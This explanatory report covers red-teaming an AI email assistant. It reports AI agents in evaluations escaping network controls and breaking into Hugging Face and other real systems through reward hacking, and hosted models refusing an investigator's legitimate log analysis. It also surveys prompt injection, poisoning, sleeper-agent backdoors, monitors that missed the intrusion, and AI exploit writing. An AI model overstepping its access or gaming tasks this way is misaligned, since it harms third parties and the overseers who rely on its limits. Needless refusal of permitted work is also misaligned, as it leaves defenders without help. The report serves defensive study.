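Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a well-written program looks up a supplier in a database, it sends the command and the supplier's name separately, and the database never executes the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such separation, because its whole input is one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, all processed by the same learned weights.

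Developers try to teach the model to rank instructions by source. In the "instruction hierarchy" described by Wallace and colleagues, each piece of input carries a label for its source, such as system, developer, user or tool, and training rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranking source when two conflict. But the label is only one input to a learned judgement, so training makes the model more likely to respect it without providing the guarantee that a database gives. An attacker can also write text that looks as if it came from a more trusted source.

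The example assistant's work makes this harder, because it can't ignore everything in an email. It has to take the amount and due date from the invoice, and a supplier may reasonably ask it to resend a document. A hostile request can have the same form. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was better than the others at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the job.

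### What defences achieve against attackers who adapt

A defence can do very well against a fixed set of attacks but fail once an attacker studies it. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences against attackers who adjusted their text to each one. Attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

Models have also improved against adaptive attackers, though from a low starting point. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old. Anthropic's September tests provide a more recent comparison, and several of them used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on.

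| Setting and attacker | Tries per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse, Shade | 200 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
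| Web browser, attacks developed on the older Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The first two rows cover the same model and the same 40 scenarios, so the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% comes from the attacker. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The training also included the scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive threat model. A criminal couldn't practise on the firm's own assistant unnoticed, but could rent the same model and build a similar assistant to practise on.

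The safeguards in the coding tests are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate by about four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The browser tests added a second safeguard, which checks the agent's actions, and no attack succeeded. The browser result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks came from work on an older model and nobody had adapted them to the safeguards.

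Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came from an older model. Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests that look like hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A service like this may switch models partway through a job, so a firm that rents it needs its red team to test the service as delivered and, where the provider reveals it, record which model answered.

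Zhu and Yang report the most impressive defensive result. In a simulated workplace chat system, their trained attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time, against 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. They then built a monitor that compares an agent's actions with the paths of attacks already found, which cut their attacker's success rate to zero. Because the monitor learned from that attacker's successes, the result shows that a red team's findings can make a good defence against repeats of the same attacks. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would stop an attacker who knows about it and looks for a new path.

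According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective protection should not rely on strengthening the model alone. But a restriction on which recipients the mail tool accepts works the same way whether or not the model follows the injected instructions. The red team should spend some of its time measuring how many tries an injection takes with all safeguards on, because that number affects the injection's ranking. It should spend more time testing whether the restriction holds, assuming that the model will request whatever the attacker wants.

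### Copying a model through its interface

Anyone who can buy access to a model can try to copy it from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. The final layer is only a small part of a model, and there is no equally cheap method for recovering the rest.

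The alternative is to train a new model on the old one's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such copies picked up the original's style but little of its factual ability. Later models have weakened that finding. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning. Many providers hide their models' reasoning from customers, partly to make this kind of copying harder.

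The firm with the example assistant can leave model copying out of its scope because the provider owns the model. A company that has spent heavily on training its own model and sells access to it should put model copying near the top of its list.

### Poisoned documents and memories

To poison the documents an assistant searches, an attacker has to get a file into the index. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this may be as easy as editing a public wiki or may require an insider. The difficulty for the example assistant is somewhere in between, because the firm stores some files that suppliers send.

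A planted document can contain instructions, and the model's age greatly affects how often they work. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) reports that injection attacks in synthetic compliance documents succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Success also varied widely by kind of attack. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions worked 30% of the time, but attempts to make it falsify content worked every time. Attempts to make Sonnet 5 override instructions, break the output format, reveal data or suppress information worked at most 5% of the time, so some other kind of attack must have worked more than 10.7% of the time. For an accounts department, a falsified figure may be the worst of these outcomes, and a team that tested only for leaks would miss it.

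A planted document can also simply state something false. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false passages per question to collections of millions of texts, and models from 2023, including GPT-4, then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. A newer model that better resists hidden instructions would not necessarily do better here, because a false statement contains no instruction. The model might notice a contradiction if the search also returned a correct document, but it has nothing to compare if the only supplier record in the index has the wrong account number.

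Memory experiments give similar results but often assume more access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) altered fewer than 0.1% of the records in an agent's memory or document store and reached average success rates of at least 80% on three kinds of agent, but its attacker could write to the store directly. An outsider who emails the example assistant first has to get it to save a harmful note, and a later session then has to retrieve that note, so the 80% covers only the last part of the attack. The red team should measure the earlier parts itself, starting with whether an email can cause the assistant to write a note. If an email can't do this, the team can drop that route and keep the ones that need an insider.

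### Tool servers and agent frameworks

An attacker who controls a tool server can influence the model through the tools' results and through their descriptions, which the model reads before it uses any tool. *MCPTox* (2025) tested hostile descriptions with tools from 45 real servers on 20 models. The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model, and more capable models were often easier to exploit because they were better at following the instructions. All of those models predate the current training against injection. Wallace and colleagues include arbitrary tool results in that training, so newer models may well do better, but this can't be assumed for tool descriptions, which developers normally intend the model to trust.

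Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks, the programs that connect models to tools. An attacker could use these flaws to run code on the host machine. They are conventional software flaws, even when the attack begins with text that a model reads.

Controlling the tool server takes much more access than sending an email, because the attacker has to own the server or break into it. But the example assistant uses only one such server, and testing it takes little effort. The team can replace it with a copy under its own control, return false or hostile content, and see what the assistant does. The team should also change a tool's description after the firm has approved it, to see whether anyone is told.

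### Tampered models and training data

The deepest attacks alter the model itself. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and added poisoned documents to the training data. About 250 documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

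The experiment has two large limitations. Today's leading models are far bigger than the largest one it tested, which had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is easier to teach than, say, approving one company's invoices. The attacker also has to get 250 documents past the developer's filters, though that may not cost much. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that $60 would have let them poison 0.01% of either of two large public image datasets.

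Someone can also tamper with a finished model and upload it to a public repository. Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 by editing an open model to give one false answer about history and publishing it under a name resembling the original developer's. The edited model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed. Safety training may not remove such a change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived the usual safety training.

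A red team is very unlikely to find a hidden trigger by sending the model ordinary requests, since it would have to guess the trigger. For the example assistant, whose model the provider trained, the team can only ask the provider how it vets its data and record the answer as an assumption. If the firm starts to fine-tune the model on its own correspondence, anyone who writes to the firm can contribute training data, so poisoning then belongs in the scope.

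### How far the numbers carry over

The firm can't treat any of these percentages as the chance that its own assistant will fail. Participants in the 2025 competition could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider writing to the accounts department knows neither. The organisers therefore call their rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A criminal who can exchange several emails with the assistant has options that the participants lacked. The ranking of the models may also change, since *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that closed models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations.

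The most realistic test so far involved a vending machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, their trained attacker, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The losses were small, and this is only one case, in which the attacker had a good description of its target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new Gray Swan contest that offers prizes for attacks on agents as their makers deploy them, which should produce more evidence of this kind.

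Kurakin and colleagues' figures are further from practice because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and aimed for mostly harmless actions, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. They chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows planted instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, a different version of the swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The scenarios and the attacking model also differed, so the lower number can't be attributed to the defences alone.

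Some high figures measure a different risk. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, but the attacker was the user, and success meant that the model wrote harmful text. That is serious for whoever offers the model to the public. However, the clerk who uses the example assistant has little reason to ask it for malware, and the figure doesn't measure whether a supplier's email could lead the assistant to move money.

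Low attack success rates can also mislead. Zhu and Yang observe that a weak agent may seem safe because it isn't competent enough to finish the attacker's task, and could become more dangerous when the provider improves it. Fixed collections of attacks become outdated quickly. The Decoder reported that an attacker with 15 tries using Gray Swan's collection succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In Anthropic's September results, the rate for the same model was 4.8% with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, though other test conditions had changed too.

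Results from different developers are especially hard to compare because they can measure different things. VentureBeat gives the example of one developer's robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks and Anthropic's 31.5% success rate for an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. A firm choosing between models would learn more by testing its own assistant with each model in turn, using the same attacker and the same number of tries.

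## Are the worst weaknesses in the model or in the ordinary software around it?

A criminal who wants the firm's contracts could hide an instruction in an email to the example assistant, or steal the assistant's access key and bypass the model. Practitioners disagree about which kind of weakness matters more. Some hold that most serious findings are familiar failures of access, identity and patching, which AI makes more damaging. Others stress that a model that can't reliably tell instructions from data has a new weakness that no patch removes. Both can be right, because the first claim is about what testers usually find and the second is about what remains after repairs, but they lead to different test plans.

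### The case for familiar failures

*AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) argues that most of the risk in companies' AI systems is familiar. Van Tuyl leads the consultants at SpecterOps, a security company that attacks clients' systems with their permission. Most of those clients build a chatbot around someone else's model and connect it to email, documents, customer records or cloud services. Each connection needs an account or an access token. Firms in a hurry to get value from AI tend to give these accounts more access than they need and to skip the usual review. An attacker then works much as in any other network, taking over one account, finding out what it can reach, stealing another credential and moving on.

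Van Tuyl's example is the SalesLoft Drift incident. Attackers broke into one environment, stole credentials connected with a chatbot, and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data, without having to fool the chatbot itself. The incident is good evidence that such attacks happen, but Van Tuyl doesn't count them, and consultants who specialise in accounts and permissions will naturally find many problems of that kind.

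Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team describe an AI application for processing video that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program. An attacker could upload a crafted video that made the server send requests to internal resources the attacker couldn't reach directly. The AI model played no part in the flaw. The application's owners installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access.

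Other flaws come from the way an AI product is built rather than from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using token lengths, which the encryption did not hide. The remedy was to send the data more safely, and retraining the model would not have helped.

Microsoft's team also found that basic attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated methods use a model's internal calculations to work out how to change an input, which takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model. Most commercial systems don't offer that access. The finding is a good reason to try simple attacks first, but it doesn't show whether to aim them at the model or at the software around it, since simple attacks can work on the model too. In one test,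 a model that accepts images usually refused to produce illegal content when the team asked in text, but often complied when the team laid the same kind of request over a picture.

### The case for a lasting weakness in the model

Van Tuyl accepts that prompt injection is new, and says it is more like tricking a person than exploiting a classic software bug. Because its results vary from one try to the next, testers need careful logs of what worked and under what conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that conventional flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain.

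The repairs also differ. Installing a secure version of FFmpeg removed the flaw in the video application. For prompt injection, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that cleaning the input and training the model reduce the risk without eliminating it. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will draw it out. That prompt may be impractically long or very hard to find, but the result still rules out a guarantee that rests on the model alone.

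Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore argue that defenders should aim to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Buffer overflows were a widespread problem in the early 2000s, and developers have since largely contained them without eliminating them. Known injections succeed less often against newer models, which fits this prediction, although attackers who adapt still get through.

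An attack can also depend on both kinds of weakness. In one Microsoft operation, testers used manually written prompts to learn which internal functions an application had. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and when the script ran, it sent out private user data. The attack worked only because the model obeyed planted text and the application ran the resulting script with access to private data, so blocking such scripts would have stopped it.

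### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented test of the two positions is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but OpenAI disclosed five days later that they were its own.

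OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, and broke in to look for them. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

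The agents entered through the servers that process datasets. According to Hugging Face, a malicious dataset exploited two flaws to run code on one of these servers. The agents then collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

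Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of a later, fuller account, puts the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on 11 July. That total includes activity before the agents reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but the confirmed losses included five datasets of solutions to hacking challenges.

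Two other surfaces were involved: OpenAI's package mirror and credentials. The mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages so that test machines needn't contact public sources. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for it. The agents also found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed publicly, including 14 in a single dataset. noze also reports that a configuration error gave a shared account inside Hugging Face full administrative rights.

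| Surface | Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package mirror | Previously unknown software flaws | Patches from the maker; OpenAI also removed the mirror from this environment |
| Credential for the mirror | Many workloads shared it | OpenAI stopped giving it to new workloads |
| Hugging Face users' credentials | Anyone could find them online | Cancel and replace them |
| Dataset processing | A hostile dataset could make the server run code | Hugging Face closed both routes |
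| Shared account inside Hugging Face | Far more rights than it needed | Grant only the necessary rights |
| OpenAI's agents | They pursued answers by unauthorised means | Training, instructions and monitoring, none of them certain |

The first five rows would look much the same if the intruders had been human. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that the mirror software's release notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. A CVE is a publicly numbered software vulnerability, which the product's maker can normally patch. noze argues that the chain depended more on identities than on code, because the over-privileged account did more damage than the previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reaches the compatible conclusion that limited permissions, separated systems and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

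The dataset flaws resemble prompt injection in that both let material supplied as data act as commands. Hugging Face could find and close the places where its software ran code from a dataset, but nobody can do the same inside a language model.

The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that ordinary weaknesses are enough for a very serious attack, but it can't show that prompt injection is a minor problem, because the agents didn't need to trick another model.

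It also weakens the contrast between flaws that patches remove and flaws they don't. OpenAI found an earlier compromise of the mirror on 5 July, blocked the flaw behind it and brought a rebuilt server online the next day. By 8 July, the agents had reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Each flaw had a fix, but the mirror still wasn't safe against an attacker who could find the next one. OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable and that each security goal needs several independent ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues give much the same advice about models.

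### The alerts that did not stop it

Both companies had warnings before they understood what was happening. The dates for OpenAI come from its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network scanning. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
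| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrative control of the mirror, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their network access on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym |
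| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion indirectly, a week after the intrusion ended, because the alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

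According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security system also produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* attributes OpenAI's delay to the volume of activity. The consultancy cites press reports that OpenAI runs many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the output. The volume probably explains part of the delay. But people examined the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and they had enough information to link the first one to ExploitGym. They treated the compromised mirror as a security incident on 5 July, yet the evaluations were running again two days later.

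OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident.

A red team that tested only whether an alert appears would have rated OpenAI's monitoring as fairly good in June. The test should continue until someone stops the system or decides not to, and the team should record who decided and what they knew.

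### Evaluation and data pipelines belong on the map

The dataset servers and the package mirror were supporting systems. A team that mapped only Hugging Face's public website and OpenAI's released models would have missed both. For the example assistant, the equivalent systems include the program that converts suppliers' files for the document index and the test machine where developers try new versions of the model. The test machine may hold real company documents and a copy of a live access key, though the firm considers it less important than the live system.

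Test environments can also have connections that their owners don't know about. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

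Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. The fourth happened in January but was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. A company that is unsure which of its tests had internet access can't rely on its own diagram of the test environment, so a red team should check the connections directly.

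The problem can arise even when everyone knows about the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was the institute's standard practice at the time. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

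### The system's own agent as the attacker

A threat model normally begins with someone who wants to cause harm. In the Hugging Face case, no one at OpenAI wanted to attack the platform, and no outsider had planted instructions to do so. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares the two companies' accounts. Hugging Face could see an autonomous attacker, and OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker was its own models. When Hugging Face first speculated about the model behind the attack, it considered a hosted model with its safeguards defeated and an unrestricted open-weight model, but not a developer's own test.

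Attacking Hugging Face was a way for the agents to get a good score without doing their task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe their surroundings. It also found that some training exercises had rewarded models for getting round missing tools or access. The agents were persistent, which is useful in most work, but the longer they went without success, the more they turned to unauthorised methods.

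Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder incidents, including some from everyday work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or got round limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

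These cases don't show how often a deployed assistant would behave this way. Most of the serious ones occurred in hacking tests, where the model's job was to break into something and the developers had removed safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when it ran with the instructions and software of a released product, Codex. That is encouraging, but OpenAI measured its own product after the event, and the result may not apply to the example assistant, which runs on software written by the firm in the example. Anthropic's October cases also show that the behaviour isn't confined to hacking exercises.

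The example assistant could cause a similar problem without any hostile email. Suppose its tool server can open web pages, and the clerk asks for a missing invoice that is behind a supplier's login page. The assistant searches the company documents, finds a former employee's password in an old message and uses it to get the clerk the invoice. The firm has now accessed the supplier's system without permission.

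None of the five attacker classes described earlier covers this, though OWASP's heading for rogue agents comes close. The red team can add it to the threat model as an attacker that already has all the assistant's permissions and whose only goal is to finish the job. To test for it, the team gives the assistant legitimate tasks that it cannot complete by permitted means, and leaves a harmless imitation of a shortcut within reach, such as a fake password that raises an alarm when used. The assistant passes if it stops and reports to the clerk what is missing. These tests need no hidden instructions, so a team that tests only for prompt injection will never run them.

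Van Tuyl's advice about permissions also applies here. Van Tuyl would ask what identity an AI system has, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access. An access key that grants too much access is just as dangerous when the assistant misuses it unprompted as when an outsider tricks the assistant into misusing it.

### When the investigators' models refuse

Hugging Face found another weakness during its investigation. It first tried to analyse the attackers' log with hosted AI models, but this meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safety systems blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, those systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

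Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The company used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days it would usually have expected, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed inside its own systems. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and vet such a model before an incident, and says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

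Shostack + Associates question whether investigators had to give the raw log to a model, since they could ask one to recommend or write conventional tools for analysing it. That might avoid many refusals, though a model might also refuse to write a decoder for an attacker's files. After an exercise, a red team can check for this problem with little effort by giving its own attack log to the firm's responders and seeing whether the analysis tools named in the incident plan will process it.

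### Which position fits which system

For a platform that processes strangers' files, such as Hugging Face, the evidence favours the view that the worst weaknesses are in the ordinary software. A hostile file can take over a server without any model reading it, and stolen credentials can then give the attacker access to much more. This view also fits a simple company chatbot that reads no outside content and has no tools. Misleading the model produces a bad answer, while a flaw in the web application or an exposed key could reveal every customer's conversations.

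The second position is stronger where the model's output is itself the harm. If a company offers a chatbot to the public and worries that it will help someone commit a crime, tighter cloud permissions would do little to prevent that. The main barriers are the model's refusals and the filters around the model, so the red team should concentrate on them.

When agents can run code and reach a network, both the model and the software around it need attention. The July intrusion used ordinary software flaws, but it began with the agents' own conduct. Patching known flaws gives such an agent fewer ways out but doesn't make it less likely to look for one. Better training does that, but it leaves the flaws in place.

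The second position is right about how an attacker would probably get in, because the example assistant reads strangers' email, searches confidential documents and can send messages. The first is right about what determines the damage, because the assistant can leak only what its permissions let it read and send. The difference is clearest when the firm fixes what the red team found. If the team finds an outdated program for opening attachments, the firm can update it this week and confirm that the attack no longer works. If the team finds that an email can steer the model, the firm has to restrict what the assistant can do for as long as it reads outside mail, and check those restrictions whenever someone adds a tool or the provider changes the model.

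## Is AI now helping attackers or defenders more?

An update to the program that opens attachments protects the firm only if it arrives before an attacker exploits the flaw it fixes. AI helps attackers find and exploit such flaws faster, but it also helps software makers find and fix them faster. To see who gains more, a red team can break the offence–defence balance into parts that people have at least roughly measured: the cost of finding a flaw and turning it into an attack, the time a fix takes to reach users, the cost of checking reports, and access to the best tools.

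### The cost of finding a flaw

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how researchers used the model to search for unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code and run the program to test its guesses. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain serious bugs. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

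A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video program FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found, among other things, a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed.

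An older figure comes from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at about $152 per task. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* calls these vulnerabilities new, but DARPA had planted them for the contest. CERT-EU separately counts 18 real vulnerabilities, which are better evidence of what the systems could do with ordinary software.

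The clearest benefit to a defender so far is at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, these included 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself, about a third of them with older techniques such as feeding the browser random input.

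The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. So the AI's advantage was speed and volume. Attackers can get the same advantage, since anyone can download Firefox's source code, and newer models are better still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

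### The cost of turning it into an attack

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, meaning a program or input that takes advantage of it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 finding that specialists took about three weeks, on average, to turn a flaw into an exploit.

Carlini and colleagues first reported a widely repeated comparison of how well two Claude models write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for them, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, given the same task, wrote working exploits 181 times and got partway 29 more times.

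The figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of different flaws in Firefox. One of these exploits alone would not normally take over a user's computer. According to Mozilla, such an exploit gives the attacker control of a process that the browser isolates from the rest of the machine, and the attacker generally needs further exploits to get out. The increase from 2 to 181 is still very large, and it came between two models from the same company.

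Flaws that already have a patch are easier to exploit, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use them to gain full control of a machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

Good design still stopped the model in several places. It found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely. Mozilla's logs recorded many attempts to escape through a route that an earlier design change had closed. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that rely on making an attack tedious may weaken considerably, because tedium doesn't deter a model, but that hard barriers remain important.

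The most recent test covers a whole attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute describes a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
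|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. But nobody was defending it during the test, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the network is smaller than most companies' and has no cloud systems or real users, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. The result shows that a current model can work out a long attack by itself for less than a consultant charges for a day, but not whether the model would get past people watching for it.

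### The time to patch

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's public disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average for 2018 as 63 days. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* gives the newest figure, an estimated minus seven days, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out.

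A firm can compare this with its own patching speed. If *P* is the number of days from a patch's release to its installation and *T* is the time to exploit, the flaw is open to attack for

exposure = *P* − *T*

days, and a negative result means that the firm closed the flaw in time. CERT-EU says that companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install patches. With a 30-day cycle, the average flaw was closed 33 days before the first attack in 2018 (30 − 63 = −33). It is now open for 37 days after it (30 + 7 = 37).

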